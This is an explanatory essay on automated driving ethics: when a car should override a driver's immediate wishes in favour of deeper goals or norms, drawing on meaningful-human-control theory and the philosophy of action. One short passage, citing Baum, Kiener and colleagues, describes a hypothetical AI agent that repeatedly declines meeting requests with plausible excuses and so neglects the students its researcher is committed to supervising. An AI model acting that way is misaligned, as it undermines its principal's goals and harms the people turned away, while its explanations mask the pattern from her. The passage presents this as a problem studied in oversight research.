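# Whether automated driving systems should act on a person's deeper goals or their immediate wishes

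## How a car comes to choose between what a person wants now and what they want overall

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does some or all of the driving. The simplest systems hold a set speed while a person steers, and the most advanced carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. With any of them, a person may want something now, such as to keep going straight, that conflicts with what they want overall, such as to get home safely. The system's designers have to decide in advance which of the two the car will act on.

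Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, illustrate the problem with an invented driver called Lucy. She is driving home in dense fog on a winter night. Her car can drive itself, but she dislikes the technology and steers by hand. She does not see a wrecked car blocking her lane. An alarm beeps, and her car cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck. Once past it, Lucy pulls over to see what has happened. The car acted on her plan to get home unhurt instead of following her steering, which was directing it straight ahead.

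Lucy would presumably be grateful, but small changes to the story make the case harder to judge. The sensors might have mistaken a bank of fog for a wreck, or Lucy might have seen the wreck herself and had a better way around it. The general question is when a driving system should follow a person's immediate wish and when it should override that wish to serve the person's own deeper goal or a norm. A norm here is a legal or moral rule that applies to people whether or not they have made it their aim.

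### What a person can still command

How much a person can ask of a car depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale is SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels: no automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). Up to Level 2, the person is the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must take over when alerted. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to be ready to take over, though Level 4 systems drive only in set places or conditions, while Level 5 systems can drive wherever a human could.

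SAE International assigns a level of driving automation to the feature in use rather than to the car, so a car may change level several times in one trip. The level also depends on the role the feature is designed to give the person, whatever the person does, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

With a supervised system (Levels 1 and 2), a person can command everything, because the wheel and pedals still work and touching them normally returns the car to manual driving. SAE International reserves the name "Automated Driving System" for Levels 3 to 5, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also apply it to supervised systems. Their wider usage suits this subject because a car can go against its driver at any level.

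A "dual-mode" car switches between human and machine driving. The 2018 edition of SAE International's taxonomy requires such a car to be able to complete whole trips either way, which excludes a car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the term more loosely and include Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The person commands everything in manual mode, but only the destination and the switch back to manual in automated mode. That switch can be slow. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) cite takeover times of between 2 and 26 seconds, enough for a car at 100 kilometres an hour to travel from about 55 to more than 700 metres. In a plain-language companion piece, *Automated Vehicles*, they question whether anyone can reasonably expect a "passenger" to take the wheel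 at any given moment.

A person has the least control in a driverless car. In one of SAE International's examples, the user enters a destination and the car does the rest. Such a car may have no steering wheel or pedals. On a campus shuttle, a dispatcher, rather than the rider, chooses the route.

In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, the Delft group behind much of this work, still considered a driverless car for all roads distant. They expected the following 10 to 15 years to bring mainly dual-mode cars and small "pods" supervised by a human, possibly remotely. The conflict between what a person wants now and what they want overall is sharpest in dual-mode cars, because the person can still take the wheel and the system can already drive without them.

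### One trip at three levels

In 1985, the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels that traffic engineers and psychologists still use. On a drive home from the office, the driver decides at the strategic level to go home and not to a bar, to leave at ten, and to take the motorway. At the tactical level, the driver carries out manoeuvres, such as passing a slow lorry, changing lane before the exit, or leaving a longer gap in fog. At the operational level, the driver turns the wheel a few degrees, eases off the accelerator, or brakes.

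Each level constrains the one below it. A driver who chooses an exit has to change lane to reach it, and has to turn the wheel a certain way to change lane. But the constraint is loose, because many ways of steering and braking would get the driver home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that someone who just wants to go home usually has no view on how to brake at each bend, any more than a train passenger does.

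Engineers have automated these levels from the bottom up. In SAE International's terms, Level 1 covers part of the operational work (steering or speed, but not both), Level 2 covers both steering and speed, and Levels 3 to 5 add the tactical work. No level includes the strategic work of deciding whether, when and where to travel, because the standard places those decisions outside the driving task. Someone still has to give even a fully automated car a destination.

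In a car with no automation, the driver's hands carry out whatever the driver decides, so any tension between a passing impulse and the plan for the evening stays in the driver's head. Once a system steers towards a destination, it can keep following the plan while the passenger acts on an impulse, so the conflict can also arise in the car's controls. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel gives an instruction at the lowest level while their own earlier instruction still stands at the highest, and both are genuinely theirs.

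A destination is also only a small part of what a person wants. Lucy wanted to arrive alive, but she would not have thought to say so when she gave her address. A system meant to serve her deeper goal has to get the rest of it either from its designers' assumptions about people in general or from evidence about her.

### From a warning to a full stop

Engineers were planning for cars to go against their drivers long before cars could drive themselves. Michon's *Selected Writings* describes a European project, completed in 1992, on "smart" electronic co-drivers that would inform, advise and warn the driver, and would intervene in certain critical circumstances. Present systems, and those imagined in the philosophical literature, allow finer gradations of response, which are described here from mildest to strongest.

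| Form | What the system does | Example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Signals a danger and leaves the command in force | The beeping in Lucy's car | Ignore it |
| Resist | Pushes against the person's hand or foot | A steering wheel that turns back towards the lane as the car drifts out | Push harder |
| Refuse | Does not carry out the command | A car that will not cross a solid line to get past double-parked vehicles | Wait, or find someone who can permit it |
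| Correct briefly | Changes speed or direction for a moment, then returns control | Automatic emergency braking; Lucy's swerve | Drive on at once |
| Take over | Disconnects the controls and does the driving | A wheel that spins freely while the car steers itself | Nothing, until the system returns control |
| Stop the car | Brings the trip to a halt | A car that pulls into the emergency lane after its driver has ignored repeated alerts | Get out, or call for help |

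Strictly speaking, a system overrides a person only when it refuses, changes or replaces their command, so a warning is not an override and resistance is a borderline case. The steps are ordered by how much of the person's command still takes effect, not by how dangerous they are. For example, hard braking for half a second on a wet road may put the occupants at more risk than a slow, orderly stop.

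The refusal in the table comes from Calvert and colleagues, in whose version the car waits until a traffic management centre permits it to cross. A passenger in a hurry has no say, though a human elsewhere does. Aircraft, by contrast, carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from one another, and pilots defer to these systems by default in split-second emergencies but can still overrule them. Designers can therefore decide separately how far a system goes against a person and how easily that person can overrule it.

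The SAE levels are no guide to either choice. SAE International excludes warnings, emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from the scale because they only inform the driver or step in briefly, which leaves the driver's role unchanged. Lucy was driving by hand when her car swerved, and on the scale she was the driver throughout. An ordinary car with emergency braking can override its driver, and a more automated car may never do so if it yields as soon as the driver touches the wheel.

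### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

The theory of meaningful human control contains the main argument against a simple policy that would avoid the problem, which is to build cars that always obey whoever is at the controls. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and their first example outside the military was self-driving cars.

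They began from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if it results from a process that is their own and that lets them recognise good reasons and respond to them. An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger in the street may fully accept that he has good reason to go out and help, but be unable to act on it because of his fear.

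Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the two halves of this theory into two conditions on machines. The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done in different circumstances, so good behaviour on one occasion does not prove tracking. They give the example of an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves in its pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. By the same reasoning, a car that brakes for every lorry except a white one against a bright sky is not tracking its occupants' reason for avoiding lorries.

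The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. If the engineers know the car's limits but regard its use as the driver's business, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car, nobody satisfies the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it is not enough for a person to have a hand on the wheel. Someone may be present and able to act but lack the information to act well, like an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may be too slow or too distracted to respond properly, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

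The standard example is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car was on Autopilot when its sensors failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and it drove into the lorry, killing the driver. According to Tesla, he had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe that the car responded to the driver's controls and would have stopped if he had braked in time. They think he intended both to hand over the driving, which they infer from his long neglect of the controls, and to arrive safely. The car acted only on the first intention. It also had no way to detect that he was in no state to step in, so it never slowed down and pulled into the emergency lane.

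The failure to notice the driver supports the argument better than the failure to detect the lorry. No policy on whose wishes come first would have helped a car that could not detect what was in front of it. In the driver's case, the car could have served his wish to arrive safely only by ceasing to act on his wish to be left alone, and nobody had designed it to do so.

Control at the top level alone is not enough either. On Michon's model, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio read it, a person controls a car to the extent that the car responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, so a passenger who has only typed in an address would count as being in control. They think this standard is far too loose. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control, and that better automation can increase control if it makes the car respond to more of the reasons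 that matter. They order those reasons on a "proximity scale" by how closely each bears on what the car does.

The theory does not settle Lucy's case or any other. Tracking requires the car to respond to the relevant human reasons, but the definition does not specify whose reasons those are, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may meet both conditions while serving bad ends. The theory does establish that the way a car responds to the wheel and pedals does not by itself prove that anyone is in control, but it does not determine what the car should do when a person's reasons conflict with one another or with somebody else's.

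### Whom an override serves

Whether a car should override a person's immediate wishes probably depends on who benefits. Some overrides protect the occupant, as Lucy's swerve did. In these cases, the system's designers can claim to serve the person's own aims, and the dispute is over whether they have judged those aims correctly and whether the person should be free to take the risk anyway.

Other overrides protect people outside the car or enforce the law. A driver who holds the accelerator down in a residential street may just want to get home sooner, and may have no deeper goal that favours slowing down. Limiting his speed must then be justified by the safety of pedestrians or by the legal speed limit.

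An override can also make the occupant help a stranger. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, Lucy's neighbour John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to stop but does not feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call, and a recorded voice orders him to put on his safety vest and go and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars like this. To get Lucy home, her car overrode only what her hands were doing, while John's car also overrides his plan to go home and directs what he does outside the car.

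## Immediate wishes, deeper goals and good reasons

Saying that Lucy's car overrides her hands but serves her plan assumes that a person can want several things from a car at once, and that some of these wants are deeper than others. Both assumptions come from the philosophy of action, which studies what people do on purpose and why. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow its vocabulary and explain it with the example of a car steering right. The driver wants to steer right to leave the motorway, and she is leaving the motorway to get home. She wants to get home so that she can go to bed early, be rested the next day and do well at work.

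### Why the driver is steering right

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished three kinds of intention. A person can intend to do something in the future, as when the driver decides at her desk to go home at ten. A person can do something intentionally, as when the driver steers right on purpose rather than because a gust has caught the car. And a person can act with a further intention, as when the driver steers right to leave the motorway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task for philosophers of intention is to work out what unites the three.

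Anscombe connected them through the question "Why?". On her account, an action is intentional if a certain sense of that question applies to it, and the same question can often be asked again about the answer. In her example, a man moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to replenish the supply of a house, and replenishes the supply to poison the people who live there. The questions end when the person says what is desirable about the thing they want. For the driver on the motorway, doing well at work may be such an answer, though Anscombe did not think that it would compel anybody to want the thing.

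Donald Davidson made the related point that a single act can have many correct explanations, with narrower ones nested inside broader ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this the "accordion effect", a phrase they credit to him. So the driver's immediate wish to steer right and her deeper goal of getting home normally both explain the same turn of the wheel. They conflict only when turning the wheel won't get her home, for instance because she has mistaken the exit.

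Michael Bratman argued that intentions for the future usually belong to larger plans. People use plans to coordinate their own actions over time and to coordinate with others, so a driver who intends to be home by half past ten can tell the babysitter. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio report that, in Bratman's view, such an intention can control behaviour, disposes the person to look for means of carrying it out and to drop inconsistent intentions, and resists reconsideration "to some extent". Alfred Mele called an intention for the present moment "proximal" and an intention for a later time "distal".

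Bratman's qualification matters for cars because people change their plans, even though plans are stable enough to be worth giving to a machine. Suppose the car is heading home and the driver suddenly steers towards the exit for a friend's house. She may have stopped paying attention and taken a familiar turning by habit, in which case the car would serve her by staying on the motorway. But she may equally have decided to visit her friend. Her immediate wish and her deeper goal would then agree, and a car that kept to the original destination would be serving a goal she no longer has. A system that treats an address typed in an hour ago as settled gives the plan more authority than Bratman thought plans have in a person's own reasoning.

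Joseph Raz extended the account beyond individual intentions by suggesting that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they organise people's more immediate intentions much as plans do. For example, a speed limit on the slip road affects how the driver brakes and steers, just as her plan to go home does.

### What the proximity scale orders

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take these ideas, which philosophers developed to explain human action, and use them to explain what a car does. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely each bears on the car's behaviour. The intention to steer, brake or accelerate is closest, plans such as going home are further away, and values and norms are furthest. They call reasons towards the far end "distal", which is a broader use of the word than Mele's because it covers both deeper goals and norms.

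The scale is continuous, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio divide it into classes only for convenience. Anscombe gives some support for treating it as continuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denied that "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" differ sharply as answers to the question "Why are you doing B?" A driver asked why she is steering right could say "I'm going home" or "I'm going to go home", with little difference between them. Almost everything people do takes time, so someone who has just started an action is still looking ahead to most of it.

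A reason's place on the scale depends partly on time. A proximal reason is closer in time than a distal one to the behaviour it explains. The order of the reasons matters, not the number of minutes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a vehicle on Mars steered from Earth. The vehicle turns away from a crater about 14 minutes after the operator intends it to, but that intention is still the most proximal reason for the turn.

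The other measure is complexity. The intention to steer right explains the car's behaviour in fine detail and is usually too simple to break down further. The plan to go home is more abstract. It consists of simpler intentions about roads, lane changes and speed, and influences the car only through them.

Different people typically hold reasons at different points on the scale. Drivers and other users tend to hold reasons close to the car's behaviour, while governments hold more distal ones, which they express in laws that limit everyone's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify who holds which reasons because this helps to establish who controls a system, or could control it. They think several parties can control a vehicle at once, including a company or a state.

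Time and complexity can rank the same reasons differently. A driver may intend to brake at a particular bend twenty minutes from now, which is a simple intention about a fairly distant moment. She may also want the car to drive considerately, which is a complex aim that applies immediately. The intention to brake is more distal when measured by time, but less distal when measured by complexity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say which measure prevails. They say that only the relative position of reasons matters, but that position is unclear in a case like this.

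Engineers have mostly used a simpler version with four classes of reason. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists these as Michon's three levels and moral reasons, such as respecting regulations. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour fits all four. For example, if the driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way the driver finds smooth.

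A car could satisfy this test at every moment and still fail the driver over the whole trip, because some deeper goals concern a pattern of behaviour and no single command conflicts with them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, software that carries out long tasks on someone's behalf. In its example, an agent manages a researcher's correspondence and turns down meeting requests, each time with a sensible explanation such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, which the researcher is committed to providing. Similarly, a car might take the slightly quicker option at each of fifty junctions and give its passenger an exhausting ride.

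### Personal goals and public norms on one line

The scale places the driver's goal of doing well at work and the speed limit on the slip road at different points along the same line. This is odd, as Anscombe's question shows. If someone keeps asking the driver why she is steering right, she will mention the exit, then her home, her bed and her job, but not the speed limit unless she cares about it. The limit applies to her either way, but it is not a further stage of anything she is trying to do.

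Norms are not more distal than personal goals when measured by time either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that John's legal duty to help is further away in time than his plan to drive on, yet the duty applies as soon as he reaches the wreck. A better reason to call the duty distal is probably that it is more general than his plan, since it binds every driver on every road, but generality alone does not make a rule something John wants.

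The difference affects how a driver can change what the car does. If the car stays on the motorway because she planned to go home, she can change her plan, but if it slows down because of the speed limit, it should still do so even if she stops caring about the limit. Acting on her goals is also meant to serve her, so she can object that the car has misunderstood what she wants. That objection does not apply to the speed limit, which exists partly for the benefit of other people.

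Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the scale as a map for designers, and they say that a car should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people. A single line is useful as a list of everything that might properly influence a car. It is a poor basis for justifying an override, because calling a reason "more distal" doesn't show whether it was the driver's own or somebody else's.

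### Four things "deeper" can mean

Even among a person's own aims, "deeper" is ambiguous. A deeper aim can be longer-term or more general, which are the two measures of the proximity scale. It can also be one that the person endorses on reflection, or one that would be good for them to achieve. People often assume that these properties occur together, and in the steering example they plausibly do. Getting home safely is a longer-term aim than turning the wheel, and it covers more of the trip. The driver would also endorse it on reflection, and it is good for her.

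An aim can be long-term without being general, and vice versa. A passenger may have planned for months to photograph a particular bridge on a July evening, but a single stop fulfils that long-term aim. The same passenger's wish to be comfortable is more general, since it applies to every bend and every use of the brakes, but it concerns the present and involves no plan.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of reflective endorsement in 1971. He pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. Another addict may have the same craving and be content with it.

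Frankfurt's distinction applies to a case in which two gamblers are being driven home by their cars, and both tell the car to turn off for a casino. One hates his habit and wishes he did not want to go, while the other enjoys gambling without regret. Both had the same original plan and gave the same command. The proximity scale orders their wishes the same way, since neither time nor complexity depends on what people think of their own desires. But the case that driving past the casino would respect the passenger's deeper wishes is much stronger for the first gambler.

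On reflection, a person can also endorse an impulse over a plan. Suppose a man who has scheduled every evening for twenty years suddenly wants to take the coast road and watch the sunset. His plan to be home by seven is the more distal reason, but he endorses the detour because he has long wanted to act on such wishes more often. A car that kept him to the schedule for the sake of his deeper goals would wrongly put the plan ahead of the goal he endorses.

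A person may also endorse an aim that is not good for them. A driver may value fast driving on empty mountain roads, understand that it could kill her, and decide after careful thought not to give it up. If the car slows down because a long life would be better for her, it is acting on someone else's view of her welfare. Something can also be good for a person without being one of their goals. A passenger who has never wanted to exercise might benefit from walking the last kilometre, but it would be strange to call the walk a goal of his.

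A "deeper goal" here means a person's own wider plan or aim. The reluctant gambler's plan to go home is one, and so is the mountain driver's commitment to speed. Whether the person endorses the goal and whether they would be better off achieving it are separate questions that must be argued case by case.

### Why intentions may be the wrong thing to follow

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the car should not follow the driver's intentions at all, whether immediate or distant. He thinks the people who developed the tracking condition have been unclear about what a reason is.

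His argument relies on a distinction that most philosophers who write on the subject accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as one that favours an action, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. For example, Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but she has been faithful, so it cannot favour killing her, and it is doubtful that even real infidelity could.

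Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place intentions, plans, goals, values and norms on their scale. Veluwenkamp says that, strictly speaking, none of these is a reason. A driver's intention to steer right, for example, is not itself a reason, though a related fact may be one, such as the fact that her exit is on the right.

This point matters because people's intentions do not always match their reasons, as Veluwenkamp goes on to show. In his example, a woman called Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. On the account he adopts, her motivating reason is her belief that it will rain together with her desire to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, however sensible she is.

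He adds that people can also make mistakes about what counts as a reason. In his example, Alida might not realise that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. She would be overlooking a reason, though, and his argument needs someone who acts on a reason that does not exist. A clearer example is a driver who has all the facts right, including that the light is red, but wrongly thinks that being late for dinner justifies going through it.

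Veluwenkamp argues that people can be wrong at every level of the proximity scale. The driver may be wrong that steering right will take her off the motorway, and she may be just as wrong that an early night will help her career. He therefore rejects the idea that immediate wishes are motivating reasons, which may be mistaken, while distal reasons are normative ones, which a car could safely follow. Baum and colleagues agree that a reason's distance from an action is independent of whether it is motivating or normative.

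The last step explains why a system should respond to normative reasons in particular. The theory of meaningful human control takes much of its appeal from theories of personal responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, on which people lack control when they cannot respond to good reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving still has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but she cannot act on her good reasons for stopping. Veluwenkamp argues that if control over one's own behaviour requires responsiveness to normative reasons, control over a machine must too. He would keep the proximity scale but put normative reasons at every point on it.

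Other writers on meaningful human control use "reasons" more loosely. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, defends this by arguing that goals, norms, intentions and values all matter to some designs, and that using one word for them keeps the theory flexible. His example is a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match but also wants to arrive safely, so the car should not take sharp bends at high speed. He leaves open whether a system should track motivating or normative reasons. His usage works well for listing what a car should take into account, but it does not help a designer when the passenger's intention depends on a false belief.

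Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's definition of a system offers a better reply, because it includes the people who use the car and allows the system to respond to reasons through them. An attentive driver who steers round a cyclist is responding to the normative reason, and a car that simply obeys the wheel will also go round him, even though it responds only to her intention. Veluwenkamp's argument therefore supports a requirement on the driver and car together. It does not show that the car must respond to more than the driver's intentions whenever she is driving well. The car does have to do so when she cannot respond to the facts herself, because she has not seen them or has no time to react.

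Engineers have not settled on one interpretation of tracking. The study of Tesla users measures a lane change against what the driver considers smooth, which makes her opinion the standard. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a method for testing whether AI models that make driving decisions respond to reasons. It describes tracking as following the reasons that justify a decision, which is closer to Veluwenkamp's view.

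### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp also argues that his correction creates a difficulty for the theory of meaningful human control, concerning reasons that are the same for everybody. If a man has a reason to visit his mother because she is his mother, the reason is "agent-relative", since it refers to him. If his reason is only that the visit would produce happiness, it is "agent-neutral", because anyone who could produce that happiness would have the same reason. Classical utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, makes all moral reasons agent-neutral.

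The argument has three premises:

- A theory of meaningful human control should make it possible to tell who is responsible when a system causes harm.
- The tracking condition plays an important part in answering that question.
- If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

He concludes that the theory, as its supporters first presented it, is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

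To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp notes that the demand for meaningful human control arose mainly from worries about responsibility. He imagines a theory on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always minimises casualties. That aim may be admirable, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the theory would offer no way to work out who was responsible.

He cites the theory's supporters for the second premise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to identify who is in control. In a 2018 paper on lorry platoons, Calvert and colleagues hold drivers fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds fully to their intentions.

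The third premise follows from the meaning of "agent-neutral". Suppose a car responds to the fact that braking will save a pedestrian. If that fact is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and the operator, knowing that the car responded to it does not single out any of them.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward. Supporters of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit a framework for engineers to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, but they would then lose the support of the theories of personal responsibility and need another basis. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility. Tracking would then concern only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone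 would determine who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues propose a different solution, based on people's roles. The researcher in their example has a reason to protect unpublished work because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy, and a reason to make time for students because she supervises them. Even if these reasons rest on considerations that hold for everybody, they apply to the software through her roles and so count as hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody has a suitable role.

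The same approach could work for someone who is driving, since a person takes on duties by getting behind the wheel. It also makes the speed limit, in a limited sense, one of the driver's own reasons, even if she does not care about it. It would not extend easily to the passenger of a campus shuttle, who is not a driver and so has no such duties. Veluwenkamp's preferred option avoids this problem. The shuttle can brake because a pedestrian is in danger, and nobody first has to show that this reason is the passenger's own.

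### Reasons that depend on what a person wants

Veluwenkamp assumes that normative reasons are facts that hold whatever a person wants. Most philosophers agree that such reasons are facts, but reason internalists think a fact gives someone a reason only if it is suitably connected to their motivations. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if "a sound deliberative route" leads from their existing motivations to doing it.

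In a footnote, Veluwenkamp considers a reply from internalists, who hold that people's reasons depend on their motivations. If they are right, the developers of the theory of meaningful human control were less mistaken than he suggests in looking at what people want. He answers that many internalists mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be wrong for a car to track the person's actual ones. Other internalists accept that someone with no concern for morality has no reason to be moral. Against them, he claims only to have shown that the theory relied on an assumption about reasons.

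When a driver has simply made a factual mistake, internalists can agree with Veluwenkamp that the car should respond to the facts and not to the driver's beliefs about them. On a simple version of internalism, a reason is a fact that helps to explain why an action would achieve something the person wants. If it is not going to rain, no such fact supports Alida taking an umbrella, however much she wants to stay dry. Internalists and Veluwenkamp disagree about drivers whose desires give them no reason to avoid harming other people.

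Veluwenkamp's account of motivating reasons is also open to question. He follows Davidson in treating them as mental states, which lets him say that they always belong to a particular person. According to the encyclopedia, treating them as mental states is now a minority view. Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about his own beliefs, so many philosophers hold that his motivating reason is what he believes she has done. Since two people can believe the same thing and act on it, returning to motivating reasons would then identify whose reason a car is tracking only if the designer also recorded who was acting on it. The case for normative reasons is unaffected, because Othello's belief is false on either account.

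### When the driver thinks the road is clear

The interpretations lead to different designs when the driver is wrong about the road. Suppose she starts to move right towards her exit while a motorcyclist is in the lane beside her. The table shows what each interpretation implies if she thinks the lane is clear, and if she knows about the motorcyclist but does not care.

| What the car acts on | She thinks the lane is clear | She knows it is not and does not care |
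|---|---|---|
| Her immediate wish | Move right | Move right |
| Her deeper goal of getting home safely | Stay in lane | Stay in lane only if a collision would endanger or delay her |
| Her motivating reasons | Move right | Move right |
| Normative reasons that hold whatever she wants | Stay in lane | Stay in lane |
| Normative reasons that depend on her desires | Stay in lane, assuming she wants to avoid a crash | Stay in lane only if doing so serves something she wants |

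If she has not seen the motorcyclist, her deeper goal and both kinds of normative reason favour the same response. Anscombe's work helps to explain why overriding her seems relatively mild in this case. An action has many descriptions, and a person may know what she is doing under some of them but not others. The driver knows that she is moving right but not that she is steering into a motorcyclist. On Davidson's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, an action is something a person does that is intentional under some description. Her action is intentional as a move towards the exit, so the car frustrates that intention when it overrides her, but it also prevents a collision she never intended.

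If she knows the motorcyclist is there and does not care, that explanation no longer applies. Her deeper goals may give the car no reason to refuse, because a collision with a motorcycle might leave her unhurt. The reason to stay in lane is then to protect another person, the motorcyclist, even if a designer classifies it as a distal reason.

Some philosophers would question whether the driver who has not seen the motorcyclist ought to stay in lane. Judith Thomson imagined someone whose light switch, through an extraordinary coincidence, will cause a flash that badly burns a neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that this person ought to leave the switch alone, since nobody could have foreseen the harm. "Perspectivists" conclude that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if the person knows it, or is at least in a position to know it. If no mirror or glance over the shoulder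 would have revealed the motorcyclist, a perspectivist could say that the driver was entitled to move right.

That would be a good defence for her after a crash, but a poor reason for the car to let the crash happen. We judge whether a person is rational or deserves blame mainly by what she ought to do given what she knows, but she would want a well-informed adviser to tell her what she ought to do given all the facts. A car deciding whether to block a turn is more like the adviser, because it may have detected something the driver has not. If there is time, the car can warn her about what it has detected and let her respond herself.

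The car may be mistaken too. Its sensors might detect a motorcyclist in the lane to the right when the driver, looking over her shoulder, can see that the lane is empty. The normative reasons then favour letting her move right, but a car that relies on its sensors will prevent her from doing so. A machine can act only on its own estimate of the facts, so a designer who accepts Veluwenkamp's argument still has to decide when the car should rely on that estimate and when it should rely on the driver's.

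## Rules for ranking wishes, goals and norms

Even a car with perfect information about the road needs a rule for conflicts between what its occupant wants now, what the occupant wants overall, and the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a short algorithm based on the proximity scale:

1. The car responds to a reason only if that reason conflicts with no more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the car responds to the most proximal.

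Under Rule 1, distant reasons can overrule nearer ones. Rule 2 still lets the person decide a good deal, because laws and travel plans determine few of the details of driving.

### Stuck behind a tractor

Suppose a car is driving Ruth to a railway station along a country road with a solid centre line, which vehicles may not cross. A slow tractor is in front. A minute ago, Ruth used the indicator to tell the car to overtake. Now the tractor is throwing mud at her windscreen, and she presses the brake to get further away from it. Four reasons bear on what the car should do, listed here from the most distal to the most proximal:

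- the law against crossing the line
- Ruth's plan to catch the 6.40 train
- her intention to overtake the tractor
- her wish to brake

No reason is more distal than the law, so the law passes. The plan to catch the train also passes, because Ruth has time to spare even behind the tractor. Overtaking fails because it would take the car over the line. Braking delays her by a few seconds, which neither breaks the law nor makes her miss the train, so under rule 2 the car drops back. If she were so late that this delay would make her miss the train, braking would conflict with her plan, and the car would not respond when she pressed the brake.

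Braking also conflicts with Ruth's more distal intention to overtake, so rule 1, read literally, excludes braking even though it has already excluded overtaking. The car would then stay close behind the tractor, doing neither of the things she asked for. A designer can avoid this by starting with the most distal reason and comparing each later one only with those that have passed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not spell this out, but the algorithm does not work without it, and the cases that follow depend on it.

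The algorithm produces the behaviour of both cars in their stories. It allows Lucy's wish to drive by hand because nothing more distal forbids it, though they note that a regulation against manual driving would have excluded it. It then rejects her steering once it conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In John's case, the legal duty to help excludes both his plan to drive home and his use of the accelerator.

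Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the algorithm as one possible policy. Other policies could rank some proximal reasons above distal ones and leave more control with the user. They think the algorithm favours safety over individual freedom and flexibility, and so gives priority to society's rules. This is only partly right, because the algorithm ranks the most distal reason highest, which promotes safety only when safety is the more distal reason.

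### Four hard cases

Suppose Ruth feels a sudden pain in her chest and tells the car to stop. Stopping is a simple wish about the present, while catching the train is a more complex plan for later, so the algorithm ranks the plan higher and the car drives on. A defender of the algorithm could reply that Ruth also wants to stay alive, and that this goal is more distal than catching the train. Once the algorithm includes that goal, it rejects the train plan and accepts her wish to stop.

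That reply works for chest pain, but less serious needs may have no such goal behind them. If Ruth feels carsick, stopping for two minutes may matter more to her than catching this train instead of the next one, even if stopping serves none of her longer-term aims. The algorithm cannot reflect this, because a reason's distance measures how remote and complex it is, and a remote, complex reason can be trivial.

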